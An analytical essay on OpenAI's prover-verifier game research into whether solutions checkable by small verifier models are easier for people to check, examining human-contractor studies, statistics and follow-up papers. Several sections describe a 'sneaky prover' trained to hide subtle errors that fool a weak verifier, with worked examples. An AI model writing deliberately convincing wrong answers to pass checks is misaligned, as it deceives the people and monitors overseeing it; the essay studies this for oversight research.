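# Whether text trained to be checkable by small models is easier for people to check

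## What it means for a solution to be checkable by a model or by a person

Checkability training trains a large language model to write solutions whose correctness a much smaller model can judge. Researchers at OpenAI introduced it in 2024, mainly with human readers in mind. A person who cannot solve a problem alone has to judge an answer mostly by the reasoning that comes with it, and that reasoning may be hard to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, asked whether training a model to satisfy a small checker would also make its reasoning easier for people to check.

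They worked with grade-school mathematics, building on a collection of word problems called GSM8K. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the collection, which contains 8,500 problems written by people. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. A problem of this sort might read: "Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father?"

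OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research for general readers, includes a solution from late in checkability training. The solution starts with Aliya's age, 3, restates that Shawna is three times as old, and computes 3 × 3 = 9. It then restates that the father is five times as old as Shawna and computes 5 × 9 = 45. A reader can check each line against the problem to see whether it follows.

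Another solution to the same problem, from a training run that went wrong, opens with a long string of promises to define "useful concepts" and "useful naming conventions". It then switches from ages to dollars, gives 3 × 5 as 190, and gives the sum of 300 and 190 as 385, which is its final answer. A person would probably reject this solution because 385 is an impossible age, without checking the steps. If the same prose had ended in 45, it would have given the reader no grounds for accepting the answer. Something similar happened when Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only for correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, while the answers stayed right.

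### One round of checkability training

The method takes its terms from the theory of interactive proofs, which studies what a weak but trustworthy verifier can learn from a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to neural networks. In one of its tasks, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign, and the prover tried to get a "yes" whether or not it did. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a spot in the image, and the verifier learned to look there. When the image contained a plus sign, the verifier could confirm it at those coordinates. Otherwise, the prover could only point to the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it.

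In the OpenAI experiment the message is a written solution. The prover is a large model from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier is a small one from the same family with roughly a thousandth of the pretraining compute (the computation that goes into a model's general training on text). The prover plays two roles under two sets of instructions. As the helpful prover it explains the solution in detail. As the sneaky prover it also has to slip in a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing the flaw out. One round then goes like this:

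1. The prover writes many solutions to one half of the problems. A program compares their final answers with the known ones, and the researchers balance the correct and wrong solutions.
2. The verifier trains on these solutions and learns to score the correct ones above the wrong ones.
3. The prover trains on the other half of the problems, in a role drawn at random each time, by reinforcement learning: it tries out solutions, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The helpful prover earns most for solutions that are correct and score highly with the verifier, the sneaky prover for solutions that are wrong and score highly.
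4. Solutions from the newly trained prover, sneaky ones included, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

Both models return to their starting weights each round, and only the verifier's training data change. A trick that fooled the verifier in round 1 is therefore among its training examples in round 2, so the sneaky prover has to find another. OpenAI's two published wrong answers to the Shawna problem give some idea of these tricks. The round 1 solution is sound until the last line, which gives 5 × 9 as 36. The round 3 solution calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 instead of 9, which makes her father 75. Its multiplication is correct throughout, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error.

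The sneaky role is meant to stop the verifier from learning a shortcut instead of checking the solution. When Anil and colleagues trained verifiers alongside provers that always cooperated, the verifiers were easy to deceive. Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers without an adversary and found that even a small one could help pick out a large model's good solutions, but they suspected that it often relied on coarse heuristics. Adding an adversary does not fully remove this danger. If helpful and sneaky solutions differ visibly in format, a verifier can learn the format and ignore the mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues tested for this with a very small classifier, which could tell the two kinds of solution apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last. This is reassuring about the later rounds, because a verifier that relied on format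 would be a poor guide to the errors a person would catch.

### Completeness and soundness

Completeness and soundness together make a solution checkable. Anil and colleagues call a verifier complete if some prover can always convince it to answer "yes" when that is correct, and sound if no prover can trick it into answering "yes" when that is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues adapted both properties to written solutions. Completeness means the helpful prover produces correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from any adversarial prover of the same class as the helpful one. No neural network fully meets these standards, so in practice they looked for a helpful prover that is usually right, a verifier that accepts most of its correct solutions, and a low false acceptance rate (the share of wrong solutions that a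 checker accepts as correct) under a limited amount of attack.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, objected that this completeness conflates correctness with checkability. A prover can get some problems wrong and still write solutions that anyone can check, and becoming right more often does not in itself make its solutions easier to check. Their own completeness condition applies only to correct solutions. They also split the work between two models, a solver trained for correctness and a translator that rewrites the solver's output in checkable form. On grade-school problems, the translator's answers were right 56.9% of the time, against 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single prover trained roughly by the 2024 method. The objection seems right, and it matters for any test with people, where better answers can easily be confused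 with clearer ones. Kim and Lee did not run a test with people.

"Correct" meant something slightly different for the verifier than for the human checkers in the OpenAI study. The verifier's training labels depend only on the final answer, and Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. The human checkers had to judge the whole solution. The two standards presumably agree for most grade-school problems.

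By analogy, Kirchner and colleagues defined outputs as legible to people if people accept them as correct and cannot be fooled by similar-looking wrong ones. The analogy omits a difference central to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026): the verifier in classical theory carries out every check exactly, but people make mistakes, at a rate that depends on effort, mental load, expertise and fatigue. Zhang and colleagues therefore set separate bounds on the chance of accepting a false claim and the chance of accepting a true one, because extra checking lowers both. If a reader has a 5% chance of seeing an error in each sound step, independently of the others, and rejects a solution at the first apparent error, they will accept a correct two-step solution about 90% of the time but a correct eight-step solution only about 66% of the time. Spelling out more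 steps may make each one easier to check, but it also gives the reader more chances to make a mistake. Whether it helps real readers overall is an empirical question, and Zhang and colleagues simulated their protocol only with models.

People also differ from small models in what limits them. Kirchner and colleagues assumed a verifier that cannot produce a solution without the prover's help. An adult can work out the age of Shawna's father in a few seconds and compare answers, however badly the solution is written. The human checkers were weak because they had a strict time limit. To account for people's ability to solve such problems themselves, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had raters judge some answers with the reasoning and some without it in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. Without this comparison, a high score may only mean that the answer was easy to verify without the reasoning.

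Separate terms are useful here because a solution that is easy for a model to check may not be easy for a person to check. Checkability is how well a verifier model can tell a prover's correct solutions from wrong ones, and legibility is how well human readers can do the same, measured mainly by their accuracy under a time limit. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found that earlier papers used "legibility" for what weak verifiers can catch, for a model judge's rating of whether a person could follow the text, and for what people themselves report. They use a fourth measure, how often a weak model reaches the right answer from part of a stronger model's reasoning. A paper that reports improved legibility may therefore have involved no human readers.

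### Why researchers use small models in place of people

Kirchner and colleagues gave three reasons for studying small verifiers as stand-ins for people. First, models already help to judge the output of other models, and this scales further than human effort alone. Second, they could vary the capability gap between prover and verifier, which nobody can do with a human workforce. They tried verifiers with anything from a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute to the same amount. Training behaved much the same when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. It became unstable with the smallest verifier, and the 385-dollar solution comes from that run. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Third, human feedback on very advanced systems may be scarce, and making their output verifiable by weaker models might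 then help people too, at least a little.

Scale and the adjustable gap would be good reasons to use small models even if they judged nothing like people. The argument from scarce feedback depends on small models judging like people, which is what the experiment set out to test. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, similarly used weaker models to judge debates between stronger ones because this cost less and allowed faster iteration. They left the comparison with human judges to later work.

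### Three meanings of transfer

Kirchner and colleagues wrote that legibility to small models "seems to transfer" to people. Three separate claims can shelter under that phrase.

The weakest claim, which we can call transfer of legibility, is that people on average judge the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as checkability training proceeds. The main OpenAI study, with seventy-five contractors, supports it. The claim could be true even if the verifier and the contractors noticed quite different things, as long as orderly, explicit writing helped both.

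Transfer of deception is the claim that wrong solutions that fool the verifier also tend to fool people. The 2024 evidence for it is a pilot with ten contractors, which the researchers themselves called potentially flawed. Even if everything that fools the verifier also fools people, people might still accept many wrong solutions that the verifier rejects. In that case, the verifier's resistance to being fooled would be weak evidence that people are hard to fool too.

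The most demanding claim is item-by-item prediction: for each single solution, the model's verdict indicates what a person's verdict would be. Anyone who replaces human raters with model raters to find out which particular solutions mislead people needs this, and matching accuracy does not establish it. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, put the point in terms of chance. Two checkers who are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors have nothing to do with each other, will both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% without sharing anything but skill. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

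κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for these two checkers and 1 for two who always agree. When Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on line drawings, and on pictures with the texture of one object and the shape of another, kappa was close to zero.

Language models' ratings can also agree with people's on average while agreeing only weakly on single cases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and model ratings of 300 samples of model behaviour. Correlations across individual samples ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models raised agreement substantially. The ratings concern manner, not correctness, so they don't show how well models' verdicts on solutions predict people's.

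### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Much of the evidence on transfer comes as a single number, the share of solutions that people judged correctly. Suppose two checkers each see 50 correct solutions and 50 wrong ones. Checker A accepts 45 of the correct solutions and rejects 30 of the wrong ones. Checker B accepts 35 of the correct solutions and rejects 40 of the wrong ones. Both score 75%, but A accepted 20 wrong solutions and B accepted only 10.

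A checker's accuracy also depends on how often the prover is right. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that if a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a rater who accepts every answer without reading it is 90% accurate. The table applies that 90% rate to checkers A and B, assuming they judge solutions the same way as before.

| Checker | Accuracy, half the solutions correct | Accuracy, 90% correct | False acceptance rate |
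|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 87% | 40% |
| B | 75% | 71% | 20% |
| Accepts everything | 50% | 90% | 100% |

When the prover is mostly correct, accuracy ranks the three in the reverse of the order that someone worried about missed errors would want. Using an equal mix of correct and wrong solutions removes the advantage of accepting everything, but accuracy still doesn't distinguish A from B.

The rate at which checkers accept correct solutions and the rate at which they reject wrong ones don't have to move together. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study of models as verifiers, the models consistently accepted a larger share of correct solutions when problems were easier, but their rate of rejecting wrong ones changed differently in models trained for long reasoning than in ordinary instruction-following models. People's rates can also change unevenly. For example, checkers who accept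 30 of 50 correct solutions and reject 35 of 50 wrong ones are 65% accurate. If more fluent writing led them to accept 45 of the correct solutions and reject only 30 of the wrong ones, their accuracy would rise to 75%, but their false acceptance rate would also rise, from 30% to 40%.

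## Seventy-five contractors checking the helpful prover's solutions

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether checkability training helps human readers by showing 75 contractors one solution at a time and giving them 45 seconds to say whether it was correct. The contractors made 15,983 judgements, about 213 each, and none worked more than four hours. They could not use a calculator, scratch paper or a chatbot. Nobody told them whether their judgements were right, so they had little chance to learn which kinds of solution were misleading them.

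The instructions were to judge the whole solution, overlook odd language and concentrate on the mathematics. Contractors did not have to solve the problem themselves. If they were about to run out of time, they had to guess from what they had read.

Some contractors probably had to guess quite often. One sample problem is to find the total weight of a container and the five animals in it, given that a pink frog weighs 50 pounds and the other animals weigh the same or a little more or less. The solution gets the right total, 260 pounds, but it includes the clause "since the pink frog is a green toad" and adds six weights by copying out the rest of the sum after each addition. Without the arithmetic, the problem and solution come to about 240 words. A contractor would have to read 320 words a minute to finish them in 45 seconds, with no time left to check anything. Contractors presumably skimmed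 solutions like this one, which would have given shorter solutions an advantage regardless of their other merits.

### Where the solutions came from

All the problems came from the GSM8K test set. The researchers collected solutions from the starting model, from the model trained only for correctness, at 3,000 and 7,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and from the helpful prover after each round of checkability training against the thousandth-size verifier. For each problem, they took one correct and one wrong solution from each of these models, where both existed. They then assigned solutions to contractors at random, so that the effects of practice and fatigue could not be mistaken for effects of training, as they could have been in the earlier pilot.

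The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance. If the others were right about 83% of the time, this raised the average by roughly two percentage points. The exclusion is sensible if the four were clicking at random, but if they were trying and failing, it removed the readers who most needed clear solutions. Either way, random assignment means the exclusion should not have favoured one model's solutions much over another's.

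The contractors made enough judgements to detect big differences in accuracy but not small ones. If the 15,983 judgements were spread evenly over eight or nine sets of solutions, each set would have about 1,800 to 2,000. At around 80% accuracy, chance alone could then produce a gap of about 2.5 points between two sets, and somewhat more because the same people and problems recur. A steady trend over the rounds is therefore more informative than the difference between any two neighbouring rounds.

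### How accurate the contractors were

Kirchner and colleagues published these results as plots, so all the values here are approximate. Kim and Lee read the plots as showing that the helpful prover solved 60% of problems and the model trained only for correctness solved 80%. OpenAI reported that checkability training improved performance half as much as correctness-only training, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

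Human accuracy has to be estimated from the main plot, whose axis runs from 65% to 85%, and from OpenAI's statement that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. If all the points lie within the axis range and "nearly twice" means at least 1.8 times, the error rate rose from 15–19% to 27–35%. The table uses values near the middle of those ranges.

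| Source of the solutions | Problems the model solved | Solutions the contractors judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | about 40% | about 83% |
| Correctness-only training, late | about 80% | about 69% |
| Helpful prover, last round | about 60% | about 83% |

The time contractors needed followed the same pattern. They slowed down on solutions from correctness-only training and sped up over the rounds of checkability training.

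### Why rewarding only the answer hurts the reader

Correctness-only training attaches no value to the text that leads up to the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, worked out what follows from this. Write x for the problem, z for the reasoning and y for the right answer. The reward that a model π can expect on the problem is the probability that it gives y, which is

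π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z).

The sum runs over every possible reasoning text. Two texts that lead to the right answer equally often have the same value, even if a person can read only one of them. Sullivan and Koller proved that this kind of training can keep raising the reward while the model's output moves arbitrarily far from human language. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of worked solutions limits this drift because the model must also reproduce the reasoning.

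The proof shows what such training permits, but a real run may drift very little. In their experiments, Sullivan and Koller found more drift under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning when the task was new to the model and training could not simply reinforce something it already did. They did not test whether people could still check the text. The proof also leaves out a small penalty, used in all of Kirchner and colleagues' runs, for moving away from the starting model. That penalty was evidently too weak in the correctness-only run.

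As the prover drifted in that run, it began to solve each question in several ways, and its solutions grew until they hit the maximum length at about 8,000 steps, when accuracy fell sharply. Under a 45-second limit, people will make more mistakes on a solution three times as long even if every sentence in it is clear. The contractors' extra errors therefore mix the effects of strange writing and length, and the study has no condition that separates the two, such as giving contractors more time with the same solutions.

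The loss was greatest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a reader's check is most useful.

Another study with human readers also suggests this. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1 as less interpretable than summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, or correct step-by-step reasoning generated by an algorithm. R1 was trained largely on whether its final answers were right. The study measured ratings, so it doesn't show how many errors these readers would have caught.

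Weak models had less trouble with DeepSeek R1. Roytburg and colleagues ranked twelve reasoning models by how well weaker models could reach the right answer from part of their reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 came third. The two studies don't contradict each other, because one compared kinds of text and the other compared models. Still, that ranking is a poor basis for expecting people to find DeepSeek R1 readable.

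### A recovery to the starting point

The title of Kirchner and colleagues' paper says that prover-verifier games improve legibility. The helpful prover's solutions were much easier to judge than those produced by correctness-only training, but only about as easy to judge as the starting model's. The abstract says that human accuracy increases over the course of training. This is true from round to round, but readers could easily take it to mean that people ended up better at judging the solutions than they had been before training, which the plots do not show.

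Each round is a separate training run that starts from the same prover and uses a better-trained verifier than the last, so the rounds do not show one model gradually learning to write more clearly. The contractors' accuracy rose from round to round and ended level with their accuracy on the starting model's solutions. Training against the weaker verifiers in the early rounds must therefore have made solutions harder to judge than the starting model's.

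This is a useful result about preserving legibility. The comparison across rounds is also the study's best evidence that the verifier affects how easily people can check solutions, because the prover, the problems and the reward stay the same. Later rounds did involve more training, since each round ended only when the sneaky prover had found convincing wrong solutions, and that took longer in later rounds. But more reinforcement learning made the correctness-only solutions harder to read, so the extra training should, if anything, have made solutions from later rounds harder to read too.

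The comparison with correctness-only training is less secure because the helpful prover solves 60% of problems and the correctness-only model solves 80%. The correctness-only model must have passed through 60% during training, and its solutions at that point may have been nearly as easy to judge as the helpful prover's. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that they could have stopped its training early, when it was less accurate but more legible, although they knew of no principled way to choose when. The 3,000-step solutions come closest to testing this, but the researchers did not match them to the helpful prover for accuracy, so we can't say how much of the 14-point advantage comes from the verifier and how much from stopping at a lower level of skill.

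The starting model was also a hard baseline to beat. It had some prior training on mathematical derivations written by people, so its solutions probably resembled ones the contractors knew from school. Perhaps nobody can judge much more than 83% of these solutions correctly in 45 seconds each. Testing the contractors on good solutions written by people would have shown how much room for improvement there was.

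### Why the helpful prover solved fewer problems

Kirchner and colleagues call the gap between 60% and 80% a "legibility tax", meaning the accuracy lost in keeping a model legible. Part of the gap may come from how they ran the training rather than from clear writing itself.

The reward in this run depended more on whether a solution was convincing than on whether it was correct. For each problem, the prover wrote a batch of solutions, and the program compared each solution's verifier score with the batch average. Any solution at or below the average earned −1, whether or not it was correct. For a solution above the average, the helpful prover gained the margin if the solution was correct and lost that amount if it was wrong. A correct solution that scored 0.2 below average therefore earned −1, while a wrong one that scored 0.2 above average earned −0.2.

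The researchers chose this reward because it worked best in practice. When they tried one that always put correctness first, the helpful and sneaky provers seemed to settle into separate styles, which gave the verifier a shortcut. They did not test that version on people.

The researchers suspected that learning to be wrong in the sneaky role also made the prover less accurate in the helpful role, where it got fewer problems right towards the end of each round. The prover also had to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier would read, with no private space for rough work. Kirchner and colleagues thought their estimate of the trade-off might therefore be too pessimistic, and suggested training a second model to turn rough work into a readable justification.

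Sullivan and Koller drew a more pessimistic conclusion from a second proof, which showed that for any limit on how far a model may drift from human language, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward. However, their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. If people usually get a problem wrong, a model that gets it right has drifted from what people would write, even if its reasoning is perfectly readable. The theorem therefore does not establish that an accurate model must be hard to check.

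### Which problems dropped out

For around a third of the problems in each round, the prover's 128 solutions were either all correct or all wrong. A balanced test needs both a correct and a wrong solution to each problem, so it has to leave these out. This excludes only problems that the prover almost always or almost never solves. If a prover solves a problem on 99% of attempts, the chance that all 128 attempts succeed is 28% (0.99^128). At 95%, the chance is about one in 700.

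Better provers are tested on harder problems. As a prover improves, it solves the easiest problems 128 times out of 128, and these leave the test. It also starts to solve some problems it never solved before, and these enter the test. Harder problems probably take longer to check, so contractors would tend to do worse on a better prover's solutions even if the writing were equally clear. Correctness-only training produced the best problem-solver, so part of its apparent loss of legibility may come from harder problems. The same bias would make the helpful prover look slightly less legible than it is when compared with the starting model.

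Lucky answers could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. When a model gets a problem right only once or twice in 128 attempts, the right answer is more likely to be luck, with a mistake somewhere in the reasoning. A contractor who notices the mistake and rejects the solution has followed the instructions, but the researchers presumably scored judgements by the final answer, which would make the rejection count as wrong. This would happen most often with the starting model, which failed on most problems. Its solutions may therefore have been easier to judge than the 83% suggests, and the helpful prover's recovery may have been less complete.

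I would guess the first effect is larger, at least for the correctness-only comparison, but the published averages aren't enough to tell. The researchers could check by comparing the provers only on problems where every prover produced both a correct and a wrong solution.

The appendix says they collected "up to one" solution of each kind, which might also mean they kept a single solution when the other kind didn't exist. The mix would then shift towards correct solutions as the prover improved. If contractors found correct solutions easier to judge than wrong ones, their average accuracy would rise even if the writing became no easier to check.

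Even with perfect balance, the test's mix of wrong solutions differs from what a user would see. Suppose a prover fails on one problem half the time and on another 2% of the time. A user would see 25 wrong solutions to the first for every one to the second, but the test takes one from each. The test therefore overweights rare mistakes on problems the model nearly always solves, relative to mistakes on problems it often gets wrong. Contractors had particular trouble with these harder problems in the correctness-only condition, so the test may understate how often readers would miss that model's mistakes in ordinary use.

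### What 83% accuracy could hide

Kirchner and colleagues reported one accuracy figure, 83%, for correct and wrong solutions together. With equal numbers of each, the contractors' false acceptance rate (the share of wrong solutions they accepted) could have been anywhere from 0% to 34%. It would be 34% if all their mistakes were on wrong solutions.

The rate could therefore have doubled between the starting model and the helpful prover, say from 12% to 24%, if contractors also accepted 90% of the correct solutions instead of 78%. There is no particular evidence that this happened, but it is a reasonable worry because the training rewards the prover for convincing a checker.

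The wrong solutions in the main experiment were also ordinary mistakes by the helpful prover, which was meant to answer correctly. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of legibility requires that similar-looking wrong solutions cannot fool people, but only the pilot showed people deliberately flawed solutions.

Someone who had to rely on these answers might not gain much from the more legible model. This estimate assumes that contractors are equally accurate on correct and wrong solutions, and that the rates in the table carry over to ordinary use. Out of 100 solutions from the helpful prover, 60 are correct, and the reader accepts about 50 of those and 7 of the 40 wrong ones. Out of 100 from correctness-only training, 80 are correct, and the reader accepts about 55 of those and 6 of the 20 wrong ones. The accepted solutions are correct about 88% of the time with the helpful prover and 90%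 with correctness-only training. These percentages are close because readers check the correctness-only solutions less accurately, but fewer of those solutions are wrong.

This calculation is crude, and small changes in the assumptions would reverse the order. Still, it suggests that the case for legibility has to rest on situations where people don't know how often a model is right or have reason to think it might deceive them.

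The timing results are easier to defend. The researchers measured how long contractors took only when they judged a solution correctly, which probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose contractors judge 60 easy solutions correctly in 20 seconds each, and 20 out of 40 hard ones correctly in 40 seconds each. Their average time for a correct judgement is 25 seconds. If clearer writing lets them judge 30 of the hard ones correctly, still in 40 seconds each, the average rises to nearly 27 seconds although nobody has become slower. A drop in the average while accuracy is rising is therefore decent evidence that people were checking faster. The drop could still come mostly from correct solutions or mostly from wrong ones, because contractors can reject a wrong solution at the first mistake they see but have to read a correct one to the end.

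### No replication with people so far

The experiment used one dataset of fairly easy problems whose solutions follow a standard pattern, and its training depended on known answers. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether the effect extended to harder mathematics, code or anything less formal. The main human test covered only one verifier size, which was probably among the more favourable because they had tuned the mixture of old and new training solutions for it.

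As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication with human checkers. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues still relied on the 2024 study for their claim that this kind of training makes solutions easier to check for people with limited time.

The task is not hard to repeat. In *HoT* (2025), participants judged whether solutions were correct with no scratch paper and two minutes for each of ten questions. That study tested whether it helps to highlight the facts that a solution takes from the question, and none of its solutions came from checkability training. When participants ran out of time, the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect", whereas the OpenAI contractors had to guess. Recording timeouts as "incorrect" means that slower readers reject more wrong solutions without having found any more mistakes. A replication would have to set its timeout rule in advance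 and report results for correct and wrong solutions separately.

Kim and Lee came closest to following up the method. Their translator, which rewrites the output of a separate solver, is much like the second model that Kirchner and colleagues suggested. It gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time. Their own version of the 2024 method raised accuracy from 9.6% to 22.3%, about a quarter of their solver's gain, whereas OpenAI reported half. But they used different models and changed several details of the training, so this isn't a clean replication of the accuracy result either.

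They did not test legibility with people. Their evidence for it is that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured over eight rounds, along with some examples they printed.

One of those examples is not very reassuring, because the solution written after training leaves more of the checking to the reader. A librarian recorded 42 borrowed books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. Before training, the translator wrote out all the steps, ending with 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it stated the 42, calculated 3 × 42 = 126, and gave 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. Both solutions leave out the addition that separates the correct one from the wrong one, so a reader has to notice the gap and do the sum,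 which is easy enough for 42 and 126.

The translator also has to defend the solver's answer, right or wrong. In Kim and Lee's proof, when the solver is wrong, the faithful translator and the sneaky one are both rewarded for tricking the verifier. The reward they used in practice is only slightly milder. A translation of a wrong answer loses 2 points if the verifier finds it less convincing than the average of its batch. Otherwise, it loses points equal to its margin above the average. They scaled the scores within batches of four, which keeps that margin below about 1.7, so a convincing translation of a wrong answer always loses fewer points than an unconvincing one. The protection against error therefore comes almost entirely from the verifier's ability to reject what the translator writes. If a person replaced the verifier, it would depend on whether the person could reject the same solutions.

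## Ten contractors checking deliberately flawed solutions

The claim that deception transfers from small models to people rests on a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues ran before the main experiment. Ten contractors judged solutions from the sneaky prover and got a fairly high share right, but that share fell as checkability training went on. The researchers plotted this trend but gave no accuracy figures in the text.

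Each contractor had one minute per solution, compared with 45 seconds in the main experiment. They judged the round 0 solutions first, then those from round 1, and so on over about a month. Any change in the contractors during that month would therefore look like a change in the solutions. The researchers suspected that learning or fatigue had affected the data and called the pilot potentially flawed. The main experiment avoided this problem but did not include the sneaky prover.

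The paper's abstract mentions none of this. It reports that human accuracy rose on the helpful prover's solutions and fell on the sneaky prover's, as if the two results were equally secure. The warning appears in the main text, a figure caption and an appendix. OpenAI's summary for general readers also omits it, and describes the sneaky solutions as ones that "initially confuse human evaluators", although people in the pilot did worse on the later ones.

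### Practice and fatigue

Practice and fatigue would normally bias the pilot in opposite directions. If the contractors improved with practice, their accuracy would have risen over the rounds had the solutions stayed equally hard. Practice alone therefore can't explain a fall in accuracy, and may have hidden part of one. Fatigue could explain a fall, because contractors who were bored or tired by the fourth week would have missed more errors even if the later solutions were no more deceptive than the early ones.

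Practice may not help equally with every kind of item. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), people who labelled images became more accurate as they went on, but mostly on the images that showed no barrier. Contractors might similarly have got better at recognising correct solutions but no better at catching wrong ones. Practice could also have lowered their accuracy because of the order of the rounds. If wrong solutions in round 0 looked messy, a contractor might have come to treat messiness as the sign of an error and then accepted tidy wrong solutions in round 3.

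Other studies disagree about how much people tire during long stretches of this kind of work. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found steady accuracy and no significant fatigue among long-term crowd workers, possibly because they took breaks or quit when they felt tired. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found signs that three people labelling successive batches were working on autopilot. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. From the fifth batch, long runs became more common for two of the three, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the same batches.

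How often errors turn up also seems to affect whether people get better or worse at catching them. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, participants watched for targets in blocks of 110 seconds. With 16 targets per block, they missed 29% at first and about 17% later. With only two per block, they missed 40% at first and as many as 76% by the end, though with so few targets the figure for any one block is unreliable. The sneaky prover's answers were mostly wrong by the end of each round, so errors were probably common in the pilot, which should have favoured practice over fatigue. But the contractors judged other solutions too, and the researchers did not report the overall mix. A month of judging mathematics is also very different from a series of two-minute blocks. Fatigue is still a possible explanation, but this evidence doesn't make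 it the obvious one.

### No clear change when the prover only had to be convincing

The same pilot included solutions from a different kind of training, in which the prover was not assigned a role and its reward was the verifier's score, whether or not the answer was right. Kirchner and colleagues called this "iterative Goodharting", after the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. The researchers then added a balanced mix of its correct and wrong solutions to the verifier's training data and started the next round.

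The contractors judged solutions from the end of each of three such rounds, in which the prover trained against a verifier about a thousandth its size. Their accuracy did not change significantly from round to round. The researchers concluded that this training made the verifier somewhat harder to fool, but that they didn't have enough evidence to say it made solutions easier for people to check.

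This result is a weak check for fatigue. The same ten people judged these solutions in the same order, so severe fatigue should have lowered their accuracy here too. But with only ten people and three rounds, a moderate fall could easily go undetected. The solutions might also have become easier to judge, which would have offset the fatigue.

If fatigue was not the cause, though, the result is some evidence against the idea that whatever fools the verifier tends to fool people. By the end of each round, this prover was also writing mostly wrong solutions that scored well with the verifier. If the idea were right, people should have done worse as the verifier improved and the prover had to find better ways around it. One possible explanation is that the sneaky prover's instructions warned of negative feedback if its flaw was too obvious. The prover without a role had no such instructions and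 could get a high score with text that no person would take seriously. The sneaky solutions may therefore have been subtle partly because of the prompt, and not only because of the verifier. The prompt can't explain the trend by itself, because it was the same in every round.

### From several blunders to one wrong division

One of the published sneaky solutions comes from late in round 0. John takes three exams in a total of three hours. The first takes 45 minutes and the second takes twice as long, and the problem is to find the length of the third. The solution correctly gives the second exam 90 minutes, but then makes three mistakes in a row:

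- It adds 45 and 90 and gets 110.
- It converts three hours into 150 minutes.
- It subtracts 110 from 150 and gets 33, which is its final answer.

The right answer is 45. A reader who checks any one of these three calculations can reject the solution.

The error is much harder to spot in a solution from late in round 3. Tom and Jerry are painting three rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers up to 400 square feet, and they split the cost equally. The solution correctly adds the areas to get 1,150 square feet. It then divides 1,150 by 400, wrongly gives the result as 3.25, and rounds up to four gallons because they cannot buy part of one. From there, it correctly calculates that four gallons cost $200 and that each of them pays $100.

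The division should give 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person pays $75. A reader without a calculator might well accept 3.25, since it looks about right and the sensible remark about rounding up distracts from it. The quickest way to catch the error is to notice that three gallons cover 1,200 square feet. The solution then takes several lines to show that x + x = 2x, which gives the reader more correct mathematics to check but no further chance of finding the mistake.

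To see whether this change was general, the researchers had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of the sneaky prover's solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. So the solutions still contained a flaw that GPT-4 could detect, but more of the text around it was sound.

That matters under a time limit. Suppose a solution has six parts, and a reader has time to check three at random and always recognises a flaw in a part they check. The reader finds at least one flaw 95% of the time if three parts are flawed, but only 50% of the time if one is. Accuracy could therefore fall a long way even if no single flaw became harder to recognise. Some of the fall might also disappear if people had time to read everything, which the pilot did not test.

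Late solutions could still contain obvious errors. In another round 3 example, Bart burns five logs a day from 1 November to 28 February, and the problem is to find how many trees he needs if each yields 75 logs. The solution counts 11 days in November, subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14, and multiplies by five to get 70 logs. It then divides 70 by 75, gets about 16.67, and rounds up to 17 trees. The right answer is eight. A person can see that a single tree would supply 70 logs, but the verifier gave this solution a high score.

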